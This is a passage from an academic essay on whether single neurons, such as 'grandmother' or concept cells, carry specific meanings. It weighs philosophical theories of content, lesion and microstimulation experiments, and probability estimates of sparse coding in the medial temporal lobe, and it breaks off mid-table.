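Effective stimuli can also look unrelated because the observer describes them at the wrong level. Roy's example is McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, in which the unit for an initial T responds to many words with unrelated meanings, such as "time" and "take". The letter units form the model's middle layer, between units for letter strokes and units for whole words. Since each letter unit responds to many words and each word activates several letter units, the middle layer satisfies both clauses of the definition of distributed representation. Researchers still treat the model as a standard example of localist coding because every unit in it has a label.

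In *A theory of the brain*, Roy concludes that a unit can respond to many concepts and still have one meaning. He attributes the many-to-many relation to the whole model, not to its units. If he is right, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be like a letter unit tested with whole words.

Plaut and McClelland had already drawn a different conclusion from the same model. They hold that a representation is localist or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. The middle layer is localist relative to letters and distributed relative to words, so they think it makes no sense to ask which it "really" is. They and Roy agree about how the unit behaves, but Roy needs only one set of entities that gives the unit an interpretation, while Plaut and McClelland ask why that set should take precedence.

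Their question has force because one can always find some set of entities relative to which a neuron is localist. A neuron that fires to a tower and a spider is localist if "tower or spider" counts as one item. The letter T is a more plausible single meaning, because every word that drives the unit begins with T, and someone who knows the label can predict that the unit will respond to "tusk" before trying it. (Word units match their labels less neatly, since they become partly active for words that look like their own.) But the modellers built the T unit to detect T, whereas the neurons of the medial temporal lobe come without labels. Winfrey and Goldberg also don't share a part the way "time" and "take" share a T, so anyone who defends the Winfrey neuron in this way has to specify what shared feature takes the place of the T.

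### Labels found after the fact

All these replies are vulnerable to the fact that any two things have something in common. Suppose an experimenter shows 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, and a neuron fires to two of them by chance. The probability that both come from the same category is 9 in 99, or about 9%. But an experimenter looking for a connection will also consider the pictures' country, decade and colours, the films in which people appeared, and whatever the patient likes or fears. If there are ten independent ways of grouping the pictures, each into ten groups of ten, the probability that the two pictures match in at least one of them is 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or about 61%. A neuron with no meaning would then receive a plausible label more often than not. Researchers who label units in artificial networks run the same risk.

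In real sessions, experimenters choose some of the pictures to suit the patient's interests, which makes accidental connections even more likely. De Falco and colleagues guard against this by comparing each neuron's effective stimuli with other pictures from the same session, so a set full of related pictures raises the average relatedness on both sides of the comparison. When the only evidence for "tower" or "frightening animal" is one pair of pictures that a researcher found striking, nobody has made this comparison.

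A label becomes informative when it predicts the neuron's responses to untested pictures. The best pictures to test are those for which rival labels predict different responses. The tower neuron should fire to the CN Tower in Toronto and not to the Colosseum if it responds to towers, and do the reverse if it responds to famous sights in France and Italy. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did something similar for people when they followed up each effective picture with new photographs of the same person.

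Morphed images make such predictions much more precise. *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning* explains that experimenters vary an image gradually because a category can have a sharp boundary even where neighbouring images differ by equal physical amounts. Its main example is a set of computer-blended cats and dogs that David Freedman and others used in 2001 to teach monkeys a boundary between the two animals. They reported that the prefrontal cortex represented the images by category.

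The blends matter because responses to ordinary cats and dogs could not have shown whether a neuron is sensitive to the category or to a visual feature that dogs have more of, such as a long muzzle. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes a second to a pure cat and 20 to a pure dog. Both explanations fit these rates, but they predict different rates for almost every blend. If the neuron follows the feature, its firing should rise steadily with the proportion of dog, from 14 spikes a second at 40% dog to 16 at 60%. If it follows the category, its firing should jump from 10 to 20 between those same two images and stay constant between 0% and 20% dog, although the physical step is equally large. The experimenter also fixes the category boundary before recording, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the results.

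A neuron that passes this test may still have a different meaning from its label. *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* describes a task in which monkeys saw cat–dog blends in steps of 10%. They released a bar during the first interval if the image was less than half dog, and during the second if it was more than half dog. In such a task, a neuron whose firing jumped at the boundary might stand for "cat", "release the bar now" or the prospect of a shorter wait. To separate these, an experimenter has to change the action or the reward while keeping the images the same. Successfully predicting responses to the blends would confirm that the neuron treats members of a category alike, but not that it ignores other objects, such as teapots.

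### What counts as "one thing"

Whether several stimuli share one meaning depends on what counts as one meaning, and Plaut and McClelland think that this is the deepest difficulty for localist theories. They begin with McClelland's grandmother, who is plainly a single thing. They then turn to Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, one of the tulips on McClelland's dining table, and a piece of toast that they imagine Bowers eating on the morning of 28 February 2009.

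Bowers encountered that piece of toast only once, so no neuron can already have been dedicated to it. He could recognise it as toast only because he had eaten other pieces before. A localist theory of how people recognise toast therefore needs units for classes as well as for individuals. But toast varies in bread, colour and topping. However finely the theorist divides the class, some further distinction will matter in some situation, and the unit's response will not reflect it. The theorist could instead give every piece of toast its own unit and let all those units contribute when a new piece appears. Plaut and McClelland reply that recognising toast would then depend on many units together, so the theory would no longer be localist. They prefer overlapping patterns of activity, in which the overlap between two patterns represents what two pieces of toast have in common and the rest represents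 how they differ.

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers repeats his 2010 answer. He writes that the theory concerns only familiar things. McClelland needs a unit for one particular tulip only if he can identify that tulip among others. If he cannot, a general tulip unit is enough, and he recognises a tulip when the unit's activity passes a threshold. Other neurons active at the same time, at every level of the visual system, could explain how vividly he sees this particular flower.

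This answer ties the choice of entities to what a person can identify, which rules out the most contrived labels, since nobody recognises "tower or spider" as a familiar thing. A reader named Max, who had written about the question for a journal issue that Bowers edited, objected in a comment that Bowers keeps calling a person a "category", although someone's grandmother is a single thing and a category is a class of things. Bowers answered that selective neurons exist at different levels of description, some for hands in general and others for one actress. That is a reasonable view of the brain, but it leaves open how to decide the level for a given neuron. A person can recognise towers in general and also tell the Eiffel Tower from the Tower of Pisa, so Bowers's criterion allows the tower neuron one meaning ("tower") or two.

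Bowers's rule that a localist unit represents only one familiar thing works against him when effective stimuli are linked by association. A patient who can tell Winfrey from Goldberg is familiar with two women, so a neuron that stood for both would break the rule. Bowers can allow for the Winfrey neuron because, on his account, a unit responds most strongly to one familiar thing and may respond less to similar ones. The neuron did fire less to Goldberg, so a suitable threshold would exclude her. But for most of the pairs of effective stimuli that Rey and colleagues compared, response strength did not differ significantly. For such pairs, Bowers would need another way to decide which of the two familiar things the neuron codes for.

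## The difference between responding to something and representing it

Bowers's general answer is that a neuron may respond to two things and still represent only one of them. In 2009 he wrote that the critical question is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one object, person or word, not whether it responds to more than one. On this view, the Winfrey neuron can respond to Goldberg without representing her. Premise 4 would then be false, because the neuron could have one specific meaning even if no observer could tell from its firing which woman was present.

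### "Responds to" and "codes for"

Bowers illustrates the distinction with McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model, which has a unit for each word it can recognise. The word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue", because the two words share three of their four letters. But nobody would say the "blue" unit represents "blur". Bowers thinks a neuron's weaker responses may be equally irrelevant to what it represents.

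The case seems clear because the model's designers labelled the units. Someone who recorded from an unlabelled unit would find a strong response to "blue" and a weak one to "blur", which a unit in a distributed code could also produce. Plaut and McClelland complain that Bowers never defines "codes for". Without a definition, we can't use the phrase to distinguish a unit that represents "blue" from one that is part of a distributed code.

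They suggest that he is really talking about where a system stores its knowledge. In such a network, knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units, and a pattern of activity is only what those connections produce for a given input. The reading model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections between the "time" unit and its letter units, so deleting that unit removes the knowledge. Deleting the "blue" unit, however, would leave the model's knowledge of "blur" intact. On this interpretation, a unit codes for a thing if the knowledge of that thing is in the unit's own connections.

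This gives Bowers a real distinction but weakens his evidence, because he relies on recordings of activity. Plaut and McClelland point out that the same spread of activity over many units can arise whether the underlying knowledge is in one place or many. Finding that a neuron responds to very few stimuli therefore doesn't establish what it codes for in this sense. An experimenter would have to find out what the brain can no longer do when that neuron is missing.

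In the reading model, a word unit can also affect other units when it is only partly active. Active word units send excitation back to the letters they contain, and McClelland and Rumelhart used this feedback to explain why people identify letters more easily in a made-up word such as "mave" than in a random string. The units for "have", "gave" and "save" all become partly active and strengthen the letters they share with "mave". When the input is "blur", the "blue" unit likewise supports the letters B, L and U while it is active. Bowers's definition does not allow a localist unit to contribute directly to representing a second thing, so he can call the "blue" unit localist only if he can explain why this support is not a direct contribution.

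### The frog and the disjunction problem

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since the 1980s, using an example from the work of Jerry Lettvin, who also coined the term "grandmother cell". *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues 1968, first published in 1959) describes fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond best when a small dark object enters their part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in lighting do not affect the response, and a moving background alone does not produce one. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But a frog will starve among motionless dead insects, and it will jump at almost any small moving object. If someone tosses small dark pellets past it, the fibres fire and the frog snaps at them.

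One could say that the firing means "fly" and the frog makes a mistake about the pellet, or that the firing means "fly or pellet" and is correct both times. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of choosing between these descriptions the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's word for an "or" statement. The choice matters because a signal that represents something can be false. If everything that triggers a signal counts as part of its meaning, the signal can never be false.

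Bowers needs a solution to this problem because he wants to exclude from a neuron's meaning some of the stimuli that make it fire. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds of solution, all of which predate the discovery of concept cells. These solutions give different results even for the frog, and also for a neuron that fires to towers and to spiders.

### Information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from correlation but requires it to be perfect. A signal carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability of a fly, given the signal, is 1. Where pellets also move past, the frog's fibres do not meet this standard for flies, though they may meet it for small dark moving things.

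If a neuron always fires to towers and spiders and never to anything else, its firing carries the information that a tower or a spider is present. It does not carry the information that a tower is present, even where towers are nine times as common as spiders, because the probability of a tower is then only 0.9, and carrying information requires a probability of 1. If the neuron also fires occasionally to other things, its firing does not even carry the information that a tower or a spider is present. By this standard, real neurons carry very little information about anything.

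Dretske also saw that information in this sense cannot be false, so he added a learning period. A signal gets its meaning from the information it carries while the creature is learning to use it, and if something else triggers it later, the signal is false. Suppose a child's neuron starts responding to towers before the child has seen a spider. The neuron then means "tower", and its later response to a spider is a mistake.

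Fodor objected that a spider would also have triggered the neuron during the learning period if one had appeared. The neuron was therefore tracking "tower or spider" from the start, and the lack of spiders was an accident. It is also hard to say when learning ends. In the experiment by Ison and colleagues, an adult's neuron that fired to a relative began to fire to the Eiffel Tower after the patient saw one composite picture. The response to the tower was an error if the learning period was over, but if learning was still going on, the neuron was acquiring a second meaning. The recording doesn't show which description is right.

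### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, developed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), compares the causes of a signal. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses make people think "horse". Horses would do so even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. Fodor calls this relation *asymmetric dependence*. On his account, a signal means A and not B if B's power to cause it depends on A's power to cause it, but not vice versa.

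The frog's fibres count as detectors of small dark moving things. If flies were white, they would no longer drive the fibres, but pellets still would. If small dark moving things in general lost their effect, flies would lose theirs too. The response to flies therefore depends on the response to the broader class, not the reverse, so the frog does not misrepresent the pellet, although it has a poor way of finding food.

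The result of Fodor's test for the tower–spider neuron depends on how each stimulus excites it. The neuron might respond to spiders only because a spider reminds the patient of a tower where she once saw one. In that case, spiders would stop exciting the neuron if towers did, so it means "tower". The neuron might instead respond to thin legs that meet at the top, which the Eiffel Tower and a standing spider both have. It then means something like "converging legs", and neither "tower" nor "spider" is the right label. Or separate groups of cells, one responding to towers and the other to spiders, might each excite the neuron directly. Neither response then depends on the other, so the test doesn't favour either stimulus, and the neuron has two meanings or one disjunctive meaning, "tower or spider".

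An experimenter could investigate which of these possibilities is true, unlike the learning period. Silencing the cells that respond to towers would abolish the response to spiders if spiders drive the neuron by way of towers, but not if the two inputs are separate. Response delays provide weaker evidence. Ison and colleagues found delayed responses in some units, which may show the kind of dependence Fodor requires, if the new picture works by bringing the old one to mind. In the units without a delay, the new responses depended on the old ones historically, since the experimenters chose each pair because a unit already fired to one member. But Fodor wanted a dependence that holds now, however the connection arose.

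### Use by later mechanisms

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that what a signal means depends on the mechanisms that use it, which she calls its *consumers*. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. The consumer of the frog's signal makes the tongue shoot out, and over the history of frogs this helped only when the tongue brought back food. On her account, the signal means "frog food" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

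This account directly denies premise 4. A beaver's slap on the water has a specific meaning even though an observer who sees it may have no good reason to expect danger. The account also suits Bowers best, because it allows a neuron to respond to many things that it doesn't represent.

Fodor replied that natural selection cannot favor detecting flies over detecting small dark moving things if nearly all the small dark moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, because a frog that caught one caught the other. Millikan's defenders answer that catching them helped only because they were food. Karen Neander accepts that a signal's function matters but focuses on the mechanism that produces it. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she argues that this mechanism's function is to respond to visible features, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Her approach is closer to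 the way neuroscientists label cells. But it helps Bowers less, because if a mechanism responds to a spider and a tower through the same visible feature, neither response is an error.

To apply Millikan's account to the tower–spider neuron, one has to know what other cells do when it fires. If its only effect is to help the patient say "tower", it means "tower", and the response to spiders is an error. If its only effect is to make her pull her hand away, it means something like "spider". If it does both, the same firing has a different meaning for each consumer. A neuron in the hippocampus might instead help to store whatever is happening in memory, which is useful whether she sees a tower or a spider. It could then mean "tower or spider" without any error, or simply "something worth remembering". The recordings of concept cells cannot decide between these possibilities, because experimenters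 recorded which stimuli made the cells fire but not how the firing affected other cells.

The disjunctive answer is therefore correct in some circumstances, but as a general policy it would give any neuron a specific meaning, since all its effective stimuli can be joined with "or". The answer does defeat the conclusion that an ambiguous neuron means nothing by itself, but it does so by abandoning the label "tower cell", which the defender wanted to keep.

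Calling the extra response an error makes it hard to explain why the patient isn't misled. The frog behaves as though the pellet were a fly, but a patient whose neuron fires to both Winfrey and Goldberg doesn't mistake Goldberg for Winfrey. If the neuron falsely represents Winfrey, the rest of her brain must ignore or correct it. A threshold may exclude the response to Goldberg, but many neurons respond about equally to two stimuli. For those, Bowers would have to posit errors that happen every time and never mislead the patient. It seems more likely that such responses are a normal part of how these cells work.

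### Meaning for an observer and meaning inside the brain

Roy avoids what he calls a philosophical discussion of the term "meaning", but his 2017 article uses two senses of it that resemble the philosophers' accounts. One is the correlation that an outside observer finds between a neuron's activity and stimuli. The other is internal to the brain and comes from the other cells that the neuron triggers. In Roy's example, when someone sees a robin, a neuron that links the bird's appearance with its song fires and helps to activate a "robin" cell, which activates cells for "bird", "animal" and "living thing" and for properties such as having wings. All the knowledge that becomes active is the internal meaning of the robin.

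Roy's external sense is more permissive than Dretske's because it requires only a correlation, not certainty. It gives the tower–spider neuron the meaning "tower or spider". His internal sense, like Millikan's account, depends on later cells, but it has no standard of success. Millikan treats the consumer's reaction to a pellet as showing that something went wrong. In Roy's internal sense, the meaning is whatever knowledge becomes active, so if a pellet activates the frog's cells for "food", the pellet means food and there is no error to explain.

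The internal sense also fits badly with the idea that a neuron has a meaning by itself. If the tower–spider neuron activated the same cells whenever it fired, a spider would make the patient think of towers. If the cells it activates depend on which other neurons are active, its internal meaning depends on those neurons too. A defender could say that the neuron weakly activates knowledge of both things and other inputs select the right one, but the neuron would then supply only part of the meaning. Roy's robin example does not show what happens in real neurons. Its "bird" and "animal" nodes come from a diagram of semantic memory that psychologists proposed in 1969, and nobody recorded the sequence he describes from a chain of real cells.

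### Removing category-selective cells

If a neuron's internal meaning depends on its effects, experimenters should be able to learn something about that meaning by removing the neuron or making it fire. In *Grandmother cells* (2016), Elizabeth Thomas and Robert French use evidence about removal to argue that highly selective cells hardly matter. They accept that such cells may exist and that a cell's firing may indicate one familiar thing, but they doubt that the brain uses the cell to recognise that thing.

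Thomas and French imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, blood sugar and so on, and then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. One extra output of its network controls a light that turns red whenever the machine is about to serve pie. An observer could rely on the light completely, but cutting its wire would not change what the machine serves. A grandmother cell might be like this light, receiving signals but influencing nothing. Alternatively, nearly all the signals for recognising a grandmother might have to pass through the cell. Thomas and French think the most likely arrangement lies between these two. The cell has some influence on later neurons, but a large group of less selective cells already drives them fully, so losing the cell makes little difference.

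The light has external meaning in Roy's sense, but no internal meaning. It carries information in Dretske's sense if it never fails, but it has no consumer in the machine, in Millikan's sense. Evidence that nothing uses a cell's output would therefore count against the cell having a meaning under some of these accounts but not others. The "time" unit in the reading model is a clear case of a bottleneck, since the model loses the word if the unit is deleted.

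Their main evidence comes from monkeys that learned to tell pictures of trees from pictures of other things, including flowers and ferns. *Categorization of complex visual images by rhesus monkeys. Part 2* reports recordings from the anterior temporal cortex of two of these monkeys. Most neurons responded to both trees and other objects. About a quarter were category-specific, for example responding to trees but not to anything else shown. None of these neurons responded to every member of its preferred category.

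Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels (2001), in *Encoding of categories by noncategory-specific neurons in the inferior temporal cortex*, then asked which neurons carried information about category. They represented each picture as a list of spike counts from the 219 recorded neurons and gave these lists to a Kohonen network, a program that groups similar lists without being told the pictures' categories. Its groups separated trees from non-trees with about 83% success. When the researchers left out the 57 category-specific neurons, performance did not get significantly worse. When they left out 49 neurons that responded to both categories but favoured one by at least seven pictures, performance fell sharply.

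The selective neurons may have contributed little because each responded to so few pictures. Their average sparseness was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for all the neurons. If half the pictures show trees, a tree-specific neuron with an *a* of 0.15 fires to roughly 30% of the tree pictures. When it fires, the picture must show a tree, but it is silent for most trees, and its silence only lowers the probability of a tree from 0.5 to 0.41. Thomas and French suspect that even together these neurons did not cover the whole category. A cell can therefore have a very specific meaning for an observer and still be of little use for sorting pictures.

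This result is weaker evidence about causation than Thomas and French suggest. The researchers left the monkeys' neurons intact and only removed the data for 57 of them from the analysis. The other recorded cells carried enough information for a computer program to sort the pictures about as well. This does not show which cells the monkey's brain used, or that the 57 neurons were uninformative, since both groups could carry the same information. The result counts against the claim that the brain *needs* category-specific cells to recognise trees, but it leaves open whether those cells represent trees.

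Brain damage provides evidence about what happens when cells are actually lost. Thomas and French argue that if small groups of cells were necessary for recognising individual people, some patients should lose the ability to recognise one person but still recognise everyone else. They know of no such case. They cite a review of 79 case studies in which patients had lost knowledge of broad categories, most often living things, and sometimes of narrower ones such as fruit and vegetables, but never of just one familiar thing. Because strokes usually destroy too much tissue for a fair test, Thomas and French also point to early Alzheimer's disease, where the damage can be more local. Such damage could remove the cells for one person if those cells lie close together, which they expect because cells that respond to similar stimuli form columns in the inferior temporal cortex.

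That expectation may not hold in the medial temporal lobe, where a single wire picked up both the Putin neuron and the Taj Mahal neuron. If neighbouring cells respond to unrelated things and each concept uses hundreds of thousands of scattered cells, local damage would slightly weaken many concepts without erasing any. Some cases might also go unreported, because someone who had lost only the ability to recognise one former colleague might never see a neurologist. The lack of cases is good evidence that recognising a person doesn't depend on a single small group of cells, but it tells us little about what any one of the scattered cells represents.

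### Stimulating face-selective cells

Making cells fire is a more direct test of their effects. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, 2006), two macaques saw pictures of faces or other things, partly or wholly hidden by visual noise, for 54 milliseconds each. They then looked at one of two targets to report "face" or "non-face", and received juice for correct answers. On some trials, the experimenters passed a weak current through an electrode in the inferior temporal cortex, which made a small cluster of neurons fire.

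Before each session, they measured how well neurons at the electrode's tip distinguished faces from other things. Their index, d′, is the difference between the average responses to faces and to non-faces, divided by the typical scatter of those responses. They called a site face-selective if d′ was above 1. Stimulation produced a significant shift towards "face" at 19 of 31 face-selective sites and at only one of 55 others. It did not produce a significant shift towards "non-face" at any site.

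The shift was larger at more selective sites. The correlation was 0.64 when the current arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture, when these neurons normally begin to respond, and was not significant when the current arrived earlier. Stimulating larger clusters of face-selective cells also had larger effects. The monkeys did not choose "face" to gain more juice, since larger shifts lost them more reward.

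This is much better evidence of use than the tree study provides. Later parts of the monkey's brain reacted to activity at these sites as they would to evidence of a face. On Millikan's account, that is a reason to think the activity means "face", because the monkey's choice succeeds only when a face is present. It also rules out the possibility that all these cells are dead ends, like the light on the food machine.

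But the experiment cannot determine the meaning of a single neuron, because even a weak current excites many neurons at once. Suppose each neuron in a cluster responded to faces and to one other thing, which differed from neuron to neuron. Stimulating the cluster would then produce a strong combined signal for faces and only a weak signal for each of the other things. This would bias the monkey towards judging that it saw a face, even though each neuron was ambiguous. The link between cluster size and effect fits this explanation as well as it fits a cluster of perfectly specific cells.

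The task also allowed only two answers. Suppose that stimulating a cluster made a picture look more like an apple, and that apples look more like faces than most other objects do. The monkey might choose "face" because it had no "apple" target. Similarly, someone could stimulate a cluster of tower–spider neurons while a monkey chose between "tower" and "other", and conclude that the neurons meant "tower". If the choices were "spider" and "other", the same current would support the label "spider". Afraz and colleagues included animal bodies among the non-faces, and masks and sculptures among the faces, so that the monkeys could not solve the task by detecting living things. This makes the monkeys' rule clearer, but it doesn't give them more ways to report what the stimulation did.

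A later experiment supports this worry. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, stimulated macaque face patches, which are regions where face-selective cells cluster. The stimulation strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces. It had no effect on their perception of many other objects, but it did affect some, including apples, cartoon houses and even certain objects that did not activate the stimulated patch. *It is not just the category* reports a similar test of whether stimulating a body-selective region affects only decisions about bodies, and attributes the effects to a complex interplay of factors.

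Bowers's distinction leads us to expect cells that respond to more things than they represent. Moeller and colleagues found the opposite case, where artificially activating a region affects how a monkey sees an object that doesn't normally activate it. This doesn't show that face patches represent apples. A patch that doesn't respond to an object normally sends no such signal while the monkey looks at it, so the experiment shows what later areas do with artificial activity, but not necessarily what the patch contributes to seeing that object.

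## What a limited set of test stimuli can establish

Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the Jennifer Aniston neuron, a cell in the medial temporal lobe (MTL) that fired to pictures of Aniston but to none of the other people in a set of 87 pictures. According to Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, it later fired to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. The two women are associated, so the new response doesn't give the neuron unrelated meanings. But it does show that a neuron's label can seem exact just because the experimenter left out other stimuli that would make it fire.

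A patient can recognise thousands of people, places and objects, so a screening session leaves out most of the stimuli that could refute a neuron's label. The weaker form of premise 1 rests on these omissions. Plaut and McClelland conclude that an experimenter can at best estimate how sparse a neuron's responses are within the sample. Roy thinks a small sample is enough. Part of their disagreement is about probability and can be settled with arithmetic.

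### What silence rules out

Roy expects a few varied tests to reveal whether a supposed category cell is part of a dense code, because most neurons in such a code are active to some degree for any concept. He still wants rigorous testing.

Suppose that a neuron responds to a fraction *a* of the things a person can recognise, and that an experimenter picks *n* of those things at random. Each one leaves the neuron silent with probability 1 − a, so the probability that all of them do is

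(1 − a)ⁿ

Rolls (2017) defines the most distributed code possible as one in which half the neurons are active for any one stimulus. A neuron in that code has an *a* of about 0.5, and the probability that it responds to none of 20 random stimuli is about one in a million. For an *a* of 0.3, the probability is 0.0008. Roy is therefore right that 20 varied stimuli would almost certainly include at least one that activates a typical neuron in a dense code.

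If *a* is 0.005, however, the probability that the neuron responds to none of 100 stimuli is 0.61. Such a neuron responds to 50 of 10,000 familiar things, and an experimenter who tested 100 of the 10,000 would probably miss all 50.

The same formula gives an upper limit on *a* when a neuron responds to none of 100 stimuli. Setting (1 − a)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an *a* of 0.0295. If the neuron responded to more than about 3% of the repertoire, the probability of complete silence would have been below 5%. Three per cent of a repertoire of 10,000 is 300, so a neuron that fires to one person and to none of 100 other things may still fire to about 300 more. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of stimuli, so it falls slowly as more are tested.

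Ruling out even one more stimulus that the neuron responds to is much harder. If there is exactly one such stimulus among 10,000, an experimenter has to show 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. At a hundred pictures per half-hour session, that would take almost 48 hours of viewing, and the wire would have to pick up the same cell throughout. Plaut and McClelland are right that nobody can prove in practice that a neuron responds to only one thing.

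Roy's argument rules out dense codes but not a code that is both sparse and multiplex. His opponents already expect a sparse code in the hippocampus. Roy himself describes a theory, proposed by McClelland and others, in which the neocortex slowly learns dense representations while the hippocampus uses sparse ones to store new episodes. A hippocampal cell that does not respond to a hundred pictures fits both theories equally well.

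Roy's test has more force in the neocortex, where the theory predicts dense codes. Rolls and Tovee showed with only 68 images how broadly face-selective neurons there responded. Roy could answer that these neurons responded mainly to faces, whereas his argument is about cells that respond across categories.

### The most selective of 850 neurons

The formula assumes that the experimenter chose the neuron before seeing how it responded. Young and Yamane's neuron is famous because it was unusually selective. Taken alone, its lack of response to 25 of the 27 faces would limit *a* to about 11% of faces. But it was the most selective of 850 neurons, and in a group that large some will look selective by luck.

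Suppose that all 850 neurons belonged to a dense code and that each responded to a random 30% of faces. The probability that a given neuron responds to exactly one of 27 faces is then 0.00076, and to exactly two, 0.0042. Among 850 neurons, we should expect 0.6 that respond to exactly one face and 3.6 that respond to exactly two, so a dense code could easily contain one neuron like Young and Yamane's. This is only a rough check, because the real neurons surely differed in how many faces they responded to, and similar faces tend to drive the same neuron. Still, it shows that a few varied tests can reveal that a typical neuron in a dense code responds to many faces, but may not reveal this for the neuron that looks most selective out of 850.

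The Aniston neuron easily passes the same check. If its *a* were 0.3, the probability that it would not respond to any of the 80 pictures that did not show Aniston alone would be about 4 in 10 trillion. The chance of finding such a cell would still be negligible with 993 units to choose from. A dense code therefore cannot explain this cell, although a sparse multiplex code can.

### Pooling the evidence from many neurons

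Nobody can test one neuron with enough pictures to measure a very low *a*, but pooling results from many neurons provides much more data. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) pooled 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They treated each unit as either responding to a picture or not, and assumed that the pictures were independent of one another, as were the units, and that every unit had the same *a*.

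Their method starts with a single neuron. Before looking at the data, they treat every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the neuron then responds to *s* of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule gives each value a new probability density proportional to

aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

For a neuron that responded to none of the 100 pictures, this curve is highest at zero. For a perfect grandmother cell whose one effective stimulus was among the 100, it peaks at 1%. If the person knows 10,000 things, the true *a* of that cell is 0.01%, so the estimate of 1% is a hundred times too high. A neuron with 99 other effective stimuli that the experimenter never showed would produce the same record.

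Waydo and colleagues then combined the data from the neurons in each session. If several neurons don't respond to any of the same hundred pictures, their common *a* is probably lower than an estimate from any one of them alone. For each session, the researchers counted how many units responded to at least one picture and how many pictures drove at least one unit. They calculated how probable this pair of counts would be for each value of *a*. This gave one curve per session, and they averaged the 34 curves.

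With a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the average curve had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%, and *a* had a 95% probability of being below 1.4%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the mean was 1.2% and the peak was at 0.70%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. They called the code highly sparse but not a grandmother-cell code.

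Silent neurons could distort this estimate in either direction. Some recorded units may do a different job and never respond to any picture, and including them would make *a* too low for the units that do represent things. When Waydo and colleagues left out half the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. The estimate could also be too high, because a unit enters the data only if it produces some spikes. A tetrode, an electrode with four recording wires, may have 120 to 140 hippocampal neurons within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five units per electrode. If the missing cells belong to the same system and almost never respond, the true average *a* is much lower. Waydo and colleagues thought this second bias mattered more and described their estimate as an upper bound.

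Waydo and colleagues also checked the model against the data. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. With an *a* of 0.54%, the model predicts that 15.9 units will respond to at least one picture and that 17.9 pictures will drive at least one unit. The observed averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. They judged the agreement very good, allowing for differences between sessions. The number of pictures does agree well, but only half as many units responded as the model predicts. For 7.9 units to respond to 16.4 different pictures, they must have averaged at least two pictures each, but the model predicts an average of 1.3. This suggests that the units do not all have the same *a*.

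### The estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron

The often-repeated estimate that each medial temporal neuron responds to 50 to 150 different things comes from multiplying 0.54% by the number of objects an adult can recognise. Waydo and colleagues took this number to be between 10,000 and 30,000, based on a 1987 estimate by the psychologist Irving Biederman. The exact products are 54 and 162. Using the peak of their curve, 0.23%, instead of the mean gives a range of 23 to 69. Plaut and McClelland add that the hippocampus probably has sparser representations than other regions, so most neurons in the brain may help represent at least hundreds of objects.

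Magyar and Collins consider a repertoire of 10,000 to 30,000 items far too small. Adults know tens of thousands of words, and people can remember thousands of pictures seen in a single day. If the repertoire includes everything a person remembers, it could contain hundreds of thousands or millions of items. With a million items and an *a* of 0.54%, each neuron would respond to 5,400 of them. The percentage comes from recordings, but the number of meanings also depends on what one counts as a separate thing, the same difficulty as with Plaut and McClelland's pieces of toast.

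The session counts also support Plaut and McClelland's case against Bowers's suggestion that all 50 to 150 stimuli might show one person. Suppose each neuron stands for one of 10,000 things, and each thing has an equal share of the neurons. A session with 42 units and 88 different things should then produce 0.37 responsive units on average (42 × 88 / 10,000), but the observed average was 7.9. Using several photographs of the same person would lower the expected number further, because the 88 pictures would then show fewer different things.

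If 19% of the neurons (7.9 responsive units out of 42) stand for the 88 things in one set, then at that rate only about 470 things can have neurons of their own. This is close to the limit of 500 that Plaut and McClelland calculated. A defender of grandmother cells could reply that experimenters choose familiar people, who have more than an equal share of neurons. But many more than 470 things are presumably as familiar to a patient as the celebrities in the experiment.

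Waydo and colleagues mention a possibility that would help the defender more. The neurons might signal that something is recent or familiar rather than store its identity. A memory system of this kind might keep track of only a few hundred items at once, and each neuron might respond to just one or a few of them. If the system were tracking about 185, an *a* of 0.54% would be compatible with exactly one item per neuron. Each neuron would then have one meaning at a time, but presumably not the same one for life. "Aniston neuron" would describe what the cell was tracking during that week in hospital. Waydo and colleagues do not test this possibility, and they note that even if it were correct, the true *a* would probably still be below 1%.

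### A nearly silent majority

Magyar and Collins tested the assumption that all neurons have the same *a*. They used counts that Florian Mormann and others published in 2008, from recordings in which patients saw an average of 97 pictures, six times each. The table compares the observed counts for 1,194 hippocampal units with those that two of Magyar and Collins's models predict, calculated from their fitted values for a set of 97 pictures.

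| Pictures that drove the unit | Units observed | Predicted with one shared *a* | Predicted with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
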